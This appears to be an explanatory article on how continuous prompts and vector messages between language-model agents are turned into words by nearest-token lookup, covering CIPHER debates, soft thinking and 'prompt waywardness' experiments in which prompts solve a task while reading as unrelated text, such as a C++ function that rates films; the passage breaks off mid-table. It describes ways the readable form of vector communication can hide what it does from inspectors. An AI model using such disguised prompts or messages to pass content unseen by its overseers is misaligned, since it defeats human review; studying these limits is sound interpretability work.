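# Misleading Nearest-Token Readings of Continuous Prompts and Vector Messages

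## Continuous prompts, vector messages and how they are turned into words

A language model reads and writes text but computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers. Anyone with access to the model's internal computation can give it vectors directly instead of text. Researchers call a sequence of vectors found by training for some task a continuous prompt, or soft prompt. A sequence of vectors that one AI agent passes to another is a vector message. To turn either into words, people commonly replace each vector with the vocabulary item whose own vector is closest, then treat the resulting string as an account of what the vectors mean. Experiments since 2021 have found prompts for which that string is unrelated to the task the model performs, and researchers disagree about how much such a reading is worth. They disagree partly over what counts as "closest" and "meaningful", so both terms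 need definitions.

### From text to vectors

Before a model receives text, a tokenizer divides it into tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) stress in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that this step determines the form of the data before the model processes any of it. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merges frequent neighbours into longer units. Qwen lists a vocabulary of 248,320 entries, including padding, for its open model Qwen3.8-27B. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) report in *One Byte, One Token* that a token from this vocabulary covers 4.35 bytes of English on average. A long word therefore often takes several tokens.

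The model then replaces each token with a vector, called its token embedding, before any other processing. It looks up this vector in a table, the embedding matrix *E*, which has *V* rows (one for each vocabulary entry) and *d* columns. In Qwen3.8-27B, each row holds 5,120 numbers and the whole table holds about 1.27 billion. In the algebra, a token is a "one-hot" vector, with a 1 at its own place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else, and multiplying it by *E* gives the token's row.

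The lookup replaces each token with a vector of *d* numbers, and the first layer receives only these vectors. It applies multiplications, additions and a few fixed functions to them, all of which work on any real numbers. No step checks whether a vector came from the table. The table's 248,320 rows are isolated points in a 5,120-dimensional space, and the model can also compute an output for any other point in that space. Models that handle images depend on this. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a separate encoder turns patches of a picture into vectors of the same width as token embeddings. The input sequence consists of the patch vectors, then a few trained vectors, then the text embeddings, which are the only vectors in the sequence that correspond to tokens.

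A model can compute an output for a vector without that output being sensible. In *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023) worry that models trained on text might not cope with vectors outside the convex hull of the token embeddings, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Their method keeps its vectors inside the hull, but prompt training can produce vectors outside it.

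### Training a continuous prompt

A continuous prompt *P* is a sequence of *L* vectors of width *d*, which the model takes in place of the embeddings of *L* tokens. Prompt tuning is the training of *P* by gradient descent while the model's own weights stay fixed. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, introduced it in this form. They put *P* in front of the embedded input and pass the joined sequence through the frozen model. Suppose the task is to label film reviews. Given a review *x* and its correct label *y*, the model assigns *y* some probability, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithm of that probability over the training set *D*:

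ℓ(*P*) = average over (*x*, *y*) in *D* of −log Pr(*y* | [*P*; *E*(*x*)])

Here *E*(*x*) is the embedded review, and the semicolon means joining end to end. The training algorithm repeatedly traces the error back through the frozen layers to the prompt and adjusts the numbers in *P* to reduce the loss. The result approximates *P*\*, the prompt with the smallest loss. For the largest model that Lester and colleagues used, a prompt of five vectors contains only 20,480 numbers, compared with the model's 11 billion weights.

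This loss does not reward a prompt for being near a token embedding. If a trained prompt does end up near sensible words, that is either a by-product of solving the task or a result of where the prompt started. Lester and colleagues describe starting from random numbers, the embeddings of common vocabulary tokens, or the embeddings of the task's answer labels. A prompt that starts on the embedding of "positive" has "positive" as its nearest token before training, at least under Euclidean distance, so finding that label there afterwards is weaker evidence than it seems.

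Prefix tuning, a closely related method, trains vectors for every layer of the model, not just for the input. A token has no fixed embedding at the deeper layers, so comparing vectors with the embedding table suits input prompts much better.

### Three meanings of "closest"

Nearest-token projection replaces each vector of a prompt by one token. Write *v* for the vector and *e*ᵢ for the embedding of token *i*. Three measures are in use:

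- Under Euclidean distance, the projection picks the token with the smallest ‖*v* − *e*ᵢ‖, the straight-line distance.
- Under cosine similarity, it picks the token with the largest (*v* · *e*ᵢ) / (‖*v*‖ ‖*e*ᵢ‖), which means the smallest angle between the two vectors.
- Under the dot product, it picks the token with the largest *v* · *e*ᵢ, the sum of the products of matching coordinates.

Applying any of them at each position turns *L* vectors into *L* tokens, and the string of those tokens is the nearest-token reading. Each token is chosen without regard to its neighbours, so the procedure does not favour grammatical strings.

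Authors often write "nearest neighbour" as if the measure were a detail. It isn't. Take a vocabulary of two tokens in two dimensions, with A at (1, 0) and B at (2, 1), and project A's own embedding. Its Euclidean distance to A is 0 and to B about 1.41, so it projects to A. Its dot product with A is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, but with B it is 1 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 2, so it projects to B. Under the dot product, the one vector in the whole plane that unambiguously stands for A reads as B. Cosine similarity sides with Euclidean distance here (1 for A, about 0.89 for B), though the two part company elsewhere:

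| Vector | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the embedding of A | A | A | B |
| (3, 0), the same direction but longer | B | A | B |
| (1, 0.4) | A | B | B |

The three measures can disagree because token embeddings differ in length. Expanding the square gives ‖*v* − *e*ᵢ‖² = ‖*v*‖² − 2(*v* · *e*ᵢ) + ‖*e*ᵢ‖². The first term is the same for every token, so Euclidean distance ranks tokens by *v* · *e*ᵢ − ½‖*e*ᵢ‖², a dot product with a penalty for long embeddings. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. The plain dot product makes no correction for length, so a long embedding such as B's can score higher than a short one whose direction is closer to *v*'s. If all token embeddings had the same length, the three measures would always select the same token.

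Some tokens may never rank first by dot product, whatever the vector. If we add C at (−1, 1) and D at (1, −2) to the example, A falls inside the triangle formed by B, C and D. A is then a weighted average of them (4/9 of B, 2/9 of C and 3/9 of D), so its dot product with any vector is the same weighted average of theirs and cannot exceed the largest of them. A can tie for first place only with the zero vector, where all four tie. *Stolen Probability* (2020) proves the general version for the layer where a model chooses its output, showing that a word whose embedding lies inside the convex hull never gets more probability than every word on the hull. This is easy to arrange in two dimensions, but enclosing a point in 5,120 dimensions takes at least 5,121 other embeddings.

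Papers use different measures to find the tokens nearest a prompt. Lester and colleagues use cosine distance. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) defines the closest token as the one with the highest dot product, and an appendix extends the definition to any distance metric. The dot product is not a metric, because it does not guarantee that every point is closest to itself. The "nearest tokens" reported in two papers may therefore come from different calculations, and a reader has to check which one each paper used.

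### The unembedding readout

A second operation, the unembedding readout, also turns a vector into tokens, and people easily confuse it with the first. To predict the next token, a model multiplies its final vector *v* by an output matrix, the unembedding matrix *W*, which holds one vector *u*ᵢ per token. The product *u*ᵢ · *v* is the token's score, and a standard function converts the scores into probabilities. For the readout, an investigator applies the same matrix to a vector from somewhere else and lists the tokens with the highest scores. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced this method in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, as a "logit lens" on the vectors that pass between a model's layers.

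The projection finds the token whose input embedding most resembles the vector, while the readout finds the tokens that would score highest as outputs if the vector were at the model's last layer. The input and output tokens at a given position normally differ, because the model's output at each position is a prediction of the next token.

The projection and the readout coincide when the model uses the same matrix for both (*u*ᵢ = *e*ᵢ, known as weight tying), the projection uses the dot product, and the readout uses the vector without normalising it. The usual readout formula, as given in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026), does normalise the vector first, shifting and rescaling its coordinates, which can change which token scores highest. Khashabi and colleagues experimented on GPT-2 models, which tie their matrices, so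 their dot-product projection is the same as an unnormalised readout.

In many current models the operations give different results because the embedding and output matrices are separate. Lopardo and colleagues note that Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters tie the two matrices, while those with 8 billion or more keep them separate. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 as untied. Qwen3.8-27B has a separate output matrix as large as its embedding table. According to *Representational Capacity* (2026), a token's input and output vectors in untied models are largely orthogonal, meaning that they point in unrelated directions. A list of tokens from one matrix therefore gives little idea of what the other would produce.

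### Vectors as messages

Language-model agents normally communicate in text, but a sending model can also pass on part of its internal state for the receiving model to compute with directly. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of such methods, distinguishes three main carriers: embeddings, hidden states and key-value caches. Embedding messages are typically weighted averages. Instead of drawing one token from its probabilities *p*ᵢ, the model sends the vector Σ *p*ᵢ*e*ᵢ, as in the protocol of Pham and colleagues, which conveys its uncertainty as well as its most likely token. Hidden states are the vectors that a layer outputs for each token, and they carry traces of the computation so far. Key-value caches, the bulkiest carrier, hold the "keys" and "values" that the attention layers compute for every token and keep for reuse. A receiver that loads them can continue as if it had read the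 sender's context itself. Nearest-token projection suits weighted averages best because they at least lie among the token embeddings, but the result still depends on the measure used. In the two-token example, a message with 60% on A and 40% on B is the vector (1.4, 0.4), which reads as A under Euclidean distance and as B under the other two measures. A hidden state may have the same width as an embedding but comes from a different stage of processing. A cache entry usually has a different width. In Qwen3.8-27B, the keys for one token in one full-attention layer amount to 1,024 numbers, so comparing them with a 5,120-number embedding requires further conversion.

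### What a reading can be an answer to

Someone who asks what a vector means may want to know which token is closest to it or what it does to the model. The first question is geometric. Once a measure of closeness is fixed, it always has an exact answer, ties aside, and finding that answer takes little computation and no run of the model. The second question is about behaviour, and only the rest of the network can settle it, because the vector acts only through the layers that come after it. Much of the disagreement over nearest tokens is about whether, and when, the geometric answer can substitute for the behavioural one.

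A faithful reading answers the behavioural question with a text that has nearly the same effect on the model when it replaces the vectors. If *t* is the text, the model's output for [*E*(*t*); *E*(*x*)] should be close to its output for [*P*; *E*(*x*)] across the inputs *x* that matter. One can measure closeness by comparing accuracy on a task or, more strictly, the probabilities for each next token. Faithfulness therefore depends on the model, the set of inputs and the tolerance. The text need not consist of the nearest tokens. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026), for instance, puts ordinary written instructions in the position of a trained prompt to see how much of its effect they reproduce. The text also need not make sense to a person, so gibberish could pass, while an accurate description of the task could fail if the model responded to it poorly.

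For the nearest-token reading in particular there is a direct check, the round-trip test. The investigator replaces each vector by the embedding of its nearest token, runs the model again with no retraining, and measures how its behaviour changes. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* describes the procedure as a substitution probe, with cosine similarity as the measure. A convenient summary is the share of the prompt's benefit that survives:

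retained share = (score after the round trip − score with no prompt) / (score with the original vectors − score with no prompt)

A value near 1 means that the nearest tokens reproduce almost all of the vectors' effect, and a value near 0 means that they reproduce almost none of it. For a vector message, the same test applies to the receiver's behaviour, and the token embeddings should come from the receiver's own embedding table.

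A high retained share establishes faithfulness only for the inputs and score used, since two prompts with equal accuracy can still differ on untested cases. A low share counts against only the text tested, and another text might do better. Under the dot product, the embedding of an ordinary word can project to a different word, as A did to B, so projection might change even a plain text prompt. Investigators who use the dot product would do well to test the projection on some ordinary text first.

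## The case that nearest tokens are informative

Nearest tokens are informative if vectors end up close to words related to what the vectors do often enough to make looking at those words worthwhile, even if some vectors have no translation. Most of the evidence comes from prompts that researchers trained for Google's T5 models in 2021, and from debates in which language models exchanged averaged token embeddings instead of text.

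### Words around trained prompts

According to Lester and colleagues, a readable prompt would ideally be natural language that describes the task, asks the model for a result, and makes it easy to see why the model responds as it does. To see how close their own prompts came to this ideal, they listed the five tokens nearest to each trained vector by cosine distance.

The five tokens nearest each prompt vector formed tight clusters. One cluster contained "Technology", "technology", "Technologies" and other forms of the same word. Another contained "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%", which share a meaning but not a spelling. Random vectors from the same space had no such clusters around them, and Lester and colleagues took this as a sign that prompts learn "word-like" representations.

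This evidence is weaker than it looks. Embeddings of related words tend to lie near one another, so any vector close to one real word will also have related words nearby. In the default setup, a prompt's 100 vectors also started at the embeddings of answer labels or of words drawn from the 5,000 most common tokens. They may simply have stayed near words related to those starting words, which a comparison with random vectors cannot rule out.

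The answer labels are stronger evidence. When a vector started from a label, that label was often still among its neighbours after training, which by itself means little. But labels also turned up when the vectors started from random numbers or common vocabulary, where nobody had deliberately put them. In those runs, the same label tended to appear near several vectors. Lester and colleagues suggest that the model learns to store the possible answers in the prompt for reference, and that starting from the labels makes this easier. Someone who didn't know a prompt's task would get a clue from such neighbours about which answers the model was choosing between.

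The words "science", "technology" and "engineering" were often among the nearest neighbours of prompts trained on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions. About 20% of BoolQ's questions belong to a "Nature/Science" category, and Lester and colleagues suggest that the prompt may partly serve to prime the model for a scientific context. Randomly drawn starting words would be unlikely to produce this pattern, so it probably came from training. Still, about 80% of the questions are about other topics, and a person who saw only those three words would wrongly guess that the whole dataset was about science.

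Lester and colleagues found little to interpret in the prompts when they read them as sequences. In long prompts, several positions often shared the same nearest neighbours. They think the prompt may have had more capacity than it needed, or the model may have had trouble tying information to a particular position. They describe tendencies and give examples but no counts, and they did not feed the neighbouring words back to the model. Their findings fit a modest version of the view, in which nearest tokens give loose, unordered hints about a prompt's subject and its possible answers.

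### Debating in averaged embeddings

Pham and colleagues make a bolder claim, because theirs is about whole messages. Their protocol, CIPHER, adapts a method in which several language models answer a question in text, read one another's answers and revise their own. Pham and colleagues object that text omits a model's uncertainty. In their example, LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, writes "9" in an arithmetic solution where the correct digit is "6". The model had given some probability to "6", but the other model receives only the "9".

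A CIPHER debate runs as follows:

1. The program looks up the token embeddings of the question and the instructions.
2. Each debater computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It divides its raw scores by a number *T*, the temperature, and converts the results into probabilities *p*ᵢ. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top token, and a high one spreads it out.
3. The debater appends the weighted average Σ *p*ᵢ*e*ᵢ to its own input, where a token's embedding would normally go, and moves on to the next position.
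4. It stops when the nearest token to its latest vector is the marker that ends a text, or when it reaches a length limit.
5. For the next round, the program joins the question's embeddings and every debater's vectors end to end. Each debater takes this sequence in directly and produces a new series of vectors.
6. After the last round, a nearest-token search turns the vectors into text. The experimenters score the answer of the debater with the lowest temperature.

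The debaters need to share a tokenizer, but they can have different embedding tables. When Pham and colleagues paired LLaMA2-70B with the older LLaMA-65B, they used the sender's probabilities to weight embeddings from the receiver's table, so every message was a weighted average of the receiver's own token embeddings.

The main experiments used two copies of one model, debating for three rounds. An automated search chose the pair of temperatures separately for each method and dataset. For LLaMA2-70B the results were:

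| Dataset | Debate in text | CIPHER | Temperatures, text | Temperatures, CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.1% | 85.0% | 0.54 and 1.00 | 0.15 and 1.75 |
| Formal Logic | 49.2% | 52.4% | 0.10 and 0.20 | 0.10 and 0.20 |
| High School Math | 39.4% | 41.5% | 0.30 and 0.49 | 0.10 and 0.82 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 64.8% | 66.0% | 0.10 and 0.20 | 0.22 and 0.60 |
| Professional Psychology | 74.2% | 75.0% | 0.01 and 0.51 | 0.10 and 0.20 |

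Each Arithmetic problem combines six different two-digit numbers by addition, subtraction and multiplication. A single answer without debate was right 79.5% of the time. The test set had 200 questions, so CIPHER's lead over text is about eight questions. CIPHER doesn't sample randomly, so it gives the same score on every run. The text scores varied between runs, by as much as 2.4 points on GSM8K, where CIPHER leads by only 1.2. CIPHER's advantage is consistent across datasets but mostly small.

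### Temperature and uncertainty

The temperatures affect readability as well as accuracy. Suppose a model at temperature 1 splits its probability 60 to 40 between two tokens. At 0.15, the same scores give a split of about 94 to 6, and the averaged vector lies close to the first token's embedding. At 1.75, the split is about 56 to 44. With a real vocabulary, the higher temperature also gives weight to thousands of unlikely tokens.

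Text debates generally went best when both debaters' temperatures were below 1, because sampling at high temperatures starts to produce nonsense. CIPHER often did best with one low-temperature debater and one high-temperature debater. Pham and colleagues think the high-temperature debater's vectors lean towards less confident choices and so complement the other debater's message. They accept that this debater may depart from natural language, and say low-temperature agents are necessary for results people can interpret.

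To find the source of the gain, the researchers tested a mixed version of CIPHER on Arithmetic. At each position, they measured the sender's uncertainty, either by the entropy of its probabilities (how spread out they are) or by how far the top probability fell short of 1. The sender produced an averaged vector where uncertainty exceeded a threshold, and its top token elsewhere. This version performed about as well as full CIPHER. When the researchers reversed the rule and averaged only where the sender was confident, accuracy dropped sharply.

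This result suggests that reading a message as text probably loses little at confident positions, where an ordinary token worked as well as the averaged vector. At uncertain positions, which account for CIPHER's advantage, the top token seems to leave out something useful. But the drop may have another cause. Both debaters were copies of the same model, and if each takes its top token wherever it is unsure, they will write almost the same answer and have little to debate.

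### Why the messages should be readable

Pham and colleagues write that a CIPHER message "remains interpretable to humans via nearest neighbor search over the vocabulary". There are good reasons to believe this, at least for debaters run at low temperature.

The best reason to think a CIPHER vector's nearest tokens are informative is that its weights are always the sender's own probabilities for the next token. As the temperature approaches zero, the vector becomes the top token's embedding and the message becomes ordinary text. Other researchers have trained working prompts that read as unrelated text, but nobody has optimised CIPHER vectors to look like one thing and do another.

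The printed transcripts also make sense. In one, two debaters with temperatures of 0.40 and 1.00 work out how much water an 18,000-gallon tank still needs after two people have pumped for two days. The converted vectors form complete sentences and calculations that a reader can check line by line. In the later round, "gallons" is repeatedly misspelled as "gallions", perhaps because the projection chooses each word piece without regard to the next, but the meaning is still clear.

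CIPHER's reported accuracies also depend on the conversion, because every scored answer was a nearest-token reading of a debater's final vectors. If the search had often returned the wrong digits, CIPHER could not have reached 85% on Arithmetic. Accuracy is a stricter check than a readable transcript, because a fluent sentence with a wrong number would be marked incorrect. However, it covers only the final answer of the lower-temperature debater. On Arithmetic, that debater ran at a temperature of 0.15, where its vectors would mostly have been close to single tokens anyway.

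### The missing substitution

Only the earlier messages influence a debate, and they reach the other debater as vectors. A round-trip test on those messages would show whether their text is a faithful reading, but Pham and colleagues do not report one. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) compares studies of vector messages and lists CIPHER among those that do not intervene on the message itself.

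Comparing CIPHER with text debate does not test the effect of converting CIPHER messages to text, because text debaters sample their own answers, at different temperatures. The mixed protocol comes closer because it replaces some averages with top tokens, but it does so while the sender is still writing, which changes everything the sender writes afterwards. A proper test would convert the message only after it was complete.

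In the first round of the water-tank transcript, both debaters wrongly have Ms. B pump three quarters of the whole tank on the first day. Their converted answers are 0 and −18,000 gallons. In the next round, the text gives the right amount for Ms. B, 3,375 gallons, and the right answer, 6,000. The receiver may have found the mistake by rereading the question, or it may have picked up a weaker signal for the right calculation from the vectors behind the wrong words. The text is equally readable in both cases, so it doesn't help decide between them.

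Final accuracy would be a much blunter measure for this test than the receiver's next-token probabilities. When Pham and colleagues replaced a partner's messages with nonsense, or with correct answers to other questions, the change hurt LLaMA2-70B's performance on GSM8K only slightly, though it did hurt that of the much smaller LLaMA2-7B. A strong receiver can evidently do without a useful message, so unchanged accuracy after replacing vectors with text would not prove that the two had the same effect. Zhang and Emu found the opposite problem in LatentMAS, a system that passes on key-value caches. Messages raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems by 15 points, but 8.33 of those points remained when the receiver got a message about a different problem, so a higher score with messages does not show that the receiver used what they were about.

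### Soft tokens inside one model

Researchers have since run something close to the missing test on a related technique, in which one model reasons by feeding averaged embeddings back into itself. *Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced one version and called its outputs "highly interpretable and readable". As evidence, the paper prints the most probable token at each step. For 43 × 34, these tokens form a clear calculation that reaches 1,462 in 96 tokens, compared with 157 for ordinary reasoning. The most probable token is not always the one nearest to the averaged vector, but the two will usually be the same when the model gives one token most of the probability.

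Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether that token also accounts for what the model does next in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*. They gave the reasoning model QwQ-32B competition maths problems and compared its predictions at nearly a million steps when the input was the full average, the top token alone, or the second most probable token alone. The predictions from the average were nearly identical to those from the top token, but often differed from those from the second token by about as much as the measure allows.

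They also built mixtures by hand, with 60% of the weight on one token and 40% on another that led to a different continuation. An unembedding readout showed both continuations in the model's first two or three layers. After that, the heavier token's continuation dominated and the other faded. This result is the strongest support so far for reading an averaged vector as a single token, because it concerns the model's behaviour and holds even when the weights are fairly close.

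Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found much the same with a different measurement. At every fiftieth step they replaced the averaged vector with its top token's embedding, then compared the model's internal vectors with and without the replacement. The average cosine similarity was 0.996 for QwQ-32B and 0.998 for the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. But most of the averages put nearly all their weight on one token. The mean entropy of the weights in QwQ-32B was 0.18 nats, about what a 96-to-4 split between two tokens would give, while an even split would give 0.69. The result is therefore little evidence about a debater at a temperature of 1.75.

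Both experiments also changed one position at a time, and small differences can build up over a long message. Wu and colleagues note that the average sometimes makes the model continue differently than the top token would, and that over a whole solution the reasoning gradually drifts from what it would have been with top tokens only. In both experiments, a model was reading its own vectors, whereas a debater receives a finished message it didn't write and may use it differently.

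Pham and colleagues want their messages to be both richer than text and readable as text, but these goals are in tension, and none of these papers resolves it. If a receiver responds only to the top token of each average, the nearest-token reading of a low-temperature message is faithful, but CIPHER should gain nothing from passing on the sender's uncertainty. If the uncertainty does help, as the mixed protocol suggests, the receiver is using information that the text leaves out. Both goals can be met to a degree if most positions are readable and a few carry more than one token can show, but the text explains less of CIPHER's gain when more of that gain comes from those few positions.

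### Newer message formats

Liu, whose survey covers CIPHER, describes vector messages in general as opaque and needing extra tools to interpret. Nearest-token search could count as one of those tools, so the disagreement over whether vector messages are readable is partly about how well that search works.

Some recent systems alter CIPHER's averages. In *MAS-BIT* (2026), which decodes text from brain recordings, two expert models send weighted averages of the embeddings of their 16 highest-scoring tokens. The system then adds a learned vector that marks which expert sent the message. The sum is no longer a weighted average of token embeddings, so its nearest token may not be the one with the most weight. An auditor who knew the added vector could subtract it before looking up the nearest tokens, but one who didn't subtract it might get a different text.

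*StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rotates and rescales a sender's final hidden states to match the embedding space, then shifts each vector 30% of the way towards its nearest token by cosine similarity. Without the shift, Qwen3-4B's average score on five benchmarks fell from 82.4% to 80.2%. Being closer to real tokens apparently makes a message slightly easier for the receiver to use, which fits the idea that nearest tokens matter.

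The receiver may still take more from the message than those tokens. In a case study, Peng and colleagues had a receiver restate a medical plan from 16 such vectors. The restatement included "koilonychia", the medical term for a nail deformity that the plan called "flat nails". Neither expression occurs in the 16 tokens the sender had written at those positions. The receiver may have recovered the detail from the vectors, or it may have added the term itself, since those tokens named the disease, Plummer-Vinson syndrome, and a model with medical knowledge could supply its usual signs.

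## Working prompts that read as unrelated text

Lester and colleagues looked at the words nearest their prompts after training. Khashabi and colleagues (posted December 2021, published at NAACL 2022) instead started with a text unrelated to the task, such as the instructions for another task, and tried to train a prompt that would solve the task while its nearest tokens spelled that text. On average, their prompts lost about 1.4% of the accuracy of ordinary trained prompts, and their nearest tokens overlapped with the chosen texts by about 94%. They call this effect prompt waywardness.

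### The hypothesis

Let ℓ(*P*) be the prompt-tuning loss, here measured on test examples, *P*\* again the best prompt, and proj(*P*) the nearest-token reading of *P*. The waywardness hypothesis covers every prompt length *L*, every model and every dataset. For each combination there is a small number Δ such that, for any text *t* of *L* tokens, some prompt *Q* meets two conditions:

- |ℓ(*Q*) − ℓ(*P*\*)| < Δ, so *Q* solves the task nearly as well as the best prompt of the same length.
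- proj(*Q*) = *t*, so the nearest-token reading of *Q* is exactly *t*.

Δ can depend on the length, the model and the dataset, but not on the text. The same small margin therefore has to cover a correct description of the task, a description of a contradictory task and a line of code. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 entries allows more than 10⁶⁵ texts of 14 tokens, so an experiment can test the claim on only a few of them. The hypothesis also doesn't define "small". Khashabi and colleagues tested a looser version, using accuracy instead of loss and partial overlap instead of an exact match.

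### Training towards a chosen text

To find such prompts, they added one term to the usual loss:

ℓ′(*P*) = ℓ(*P*) + γ · ‖*P* − *E*(*t*)‖² / *L*

ℓ is measured on the training examples, and *E*(*t*) is the embedded target text. The added term is the squared Euclidean distance between each prompt vector and the embedding of the token it should project to, averaged over the *L* positions. The weight γ (gamma) sets how much this distance counts. At γ = 0, the formula reduces to ordinary prompt tuning. When γ is very large, the vectors stay almost exactly at the embeddings of the target text, so the prompt works no better than the text itself would.

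Between these extremes, training settles where the two terms balance. The penalty pulls each vector towards its token with a strength of 2γ/*L* times the distance between them. A vector ends up far from its token only if moving it there reduces the task loss enough to offset the penalty.

Training starts from *E*(*t*), so the vectors begin on the right tokens and the algorithm has to improve task performance without moving them too far. For comparison, Khashabi and colleagues trained a second prompt with the same starting point and length but with γ = 0, so the two differ only in the penalty. They found that starting these unconstrained prompts from the target text, rather than from common words as usual, made no meaningful difference to their accuracy.

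The penalty uses Euclidean distance, while the paper defines the reading by the dot product. This mismatch evidently caused little trouble in GPT-2, where the readings for one dataset overlapped with their targets by 98.1%.

### Five tasks and 62 texts

The main experiment used GPT-2 Large, an open model with 774 million weights that OpenAI released in 2019, and five standard classification datasets. In SST-2 the model labels film reviews as positive or negative, and in SST-5 it rates them on a five-step scale. In AGNews it identifies the topic of a news item, in Subj it labels a sentence as subjective or objective, and in TREC it classifies a question by the type of answer it calls for.

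Of the 62 target texts, 32 were instructions for other tasks, from a collection called Natural-Instructions, and 30 were random sentences from the Pile, a large text corpus. The random sentences shared few or no words with a true description of the five tasks, and averaged about 14 tokens to match the instructions. Every text served as the target for every dataset, with three random seeds, γ = 0.01 and 2,000 training steps of eight examples each. Each of the 930 training runs took about six minutes on a single A100 graphics processor, so producing a misleading prompt took little compute.

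Khashabi and colleagues used prompt F1 to measure how closely the reading matched the target. Prompt F1 combines the share of the reading's words that occur in the target with the share of the target's words that occur in the reading. It ignores punctuation and articles and treats different forms of a word as the same. If one word of a 19-word sentence is wrong, both shares are 18/19 and prompt F1 is 94.7%.

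| Dataset | Labels | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, pulled to unrelated text | Relative drop | Prompt F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| SST-5 | 5 | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% |
| AGNews | 4 | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4% |
| Subj | 2 | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9% |
| TREC | 6 | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1% |

The drops are relative, so the loss of one percentage point on SST-5 counts as 2.0%. On four of the five datasets, a typical reading had at most about one wrong word. TREC is the exception, with roughly one word in seven wrong. Khashabi and colleagues suggest that effective prompts are harder to learn for TREC, and earlier work supports them. In *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained prompts for the same model on only 16 examples. These prompts averaged 35.9%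 on TREC, below the 38.7% the model scored with no prompt.

The type of target text affected accuracy, which the paper does not discuss. Instructions for other tasks lowered accuracy more than random sentences did on every dataset, by an average of 2.2% against 0.6%. On AGNews the random sentences did not lower it at all. Perhaps vectors that lie near an instruction push the model slightly towards following it, and training has to cancel that push. The instructions may also differ from the random sentences in other ways. Either way, the target text seems to influence the model somewhat, but the drop in accuracy never exceeded 3.3%.

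These figures are all averages, but the hypothesis is about *any* text. If the method had worked badly on one or two of the 62 texts, the averages would barely have changed. The lowest score among the texts would have been a better test than the mean.

### A C++ function that rates films

In one of the printed examples, the target is a one-line C++ function called `clamp`, which keeps a number between a minimum and a maximum. The task was SST-5, which involves rating film reviews on a five-point scale and has nothing to do with the function.

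Training began with the token embeddings of that line of code. Over 2,000 steps, the algorithm moved the vectors to reduce the model's errors on film reviews, while the penalty kept them near their starting points. At the end, the nearest tokens still spelled the complete function, with a prompt F1 of 100%, so anyone who looked them up would have seen valid code and no sign of films. With those vectors in the prompt, GPT-2 Large gave the right rating 50.5% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among five ratings. Unconstrained prompts that started from random sentences also averaged 50.5%.

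The paper also reports some imperfect readings of the same target. In one, "terrible" replaces the comma inside `std::min(max_val, val)`, and accuracy is 52.0%. In another, "This" also replaces the closing brace, and accuracy is 53.3%. For an unrelated sentence about people who are not "passive sheep", the exact version scored 51.2%, while a version that read "terrible sheep" scored 53.6%.

The word "Terrible" is probably one of the task's answers, since the setup follows that of Min and colleagues, whose example of an answer for a negative review is "It was terrible". Label words also turned up near the prompts of Lester and colleagues. In the AGNews examples, the stray words include "Category" and "Messi", which would suit sorting news by topic. An inspector would have learned more from the one word that looked out of place than from all the others. But the researchers picked these few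 examples, and the exact readings contain no such clue. An exact match also didn't always reduce accuracy, since the AGNews prompt with a perfect reading scored 89.2%, higher than the three printed prompts whose readings had errors.

### Penalty strength, length and model size

On SST-2 and AGNews, Khashabi and colleagues varied γ from 0 to 0.03. As γ rose, the readings got closer to the target texts and accuracy fell slowly. Some settings gave a prompt F1 near 100% and lost less than 1% of the accuracy. The imperfect readings in the main table are therefore partly due to the choice of γ, since a stronger penalty would have corrected some of the wrong words while reducing accuracy a little more.

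The length of the target text mattered more. On AGNews the researchers compared target texts of 4, 7, 14, 28 and 56 tokens. At four tokens, prompt F1 stayed under 60%, so roughly two words in five or more were wrong. From 14 tokens upwards, it was close to 100%, with little loss of accuracy. Khashabi and colleagues think that a very short prompt has too little capacity to both perform the task and match the target text. The formula divides the penalty by *L*, so each vector was held to its token three and a half times as strongly at four tokens as at 14, yet the vectors still moved far enough to change the words. A nearest-token reading of three or four tokens may therefore be harder to fake than a reading of a whole sentence, at least in GPT-2 Large.

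Khashabi and colleagues also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on SST-2, with the 30 random sentences as targets. For each size they picked a γ that kept prompt F1 above 98%. The smallest model, with 124 million weights, lost 1.2% of its accuracy. The two middle sizes lost between 0.5% and 0.7%, and the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, lost 0.2%. They conclude that larger models are more wayward and attribute this to depth, since more layers can do more with a small change at the input. The trend is plausible, but it comes from one dataset and one family of models, and the losses differ by at most one percentage point.

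### Prompts that read as the right task

If a nearest-token reading reflected what a prompt does, working prompts should be easier to find near a true description of the task than near irrelevant text. To test this, Khashabi and colleagues wrote five correct descriptions for each dataset and used them as target texts, with the same training and γ.

| Dataset | Accuracy, unrelated text | Drop | Accuracy, true description | Drop |
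|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.9% | 0.6% | 90.9% | 1.0% |
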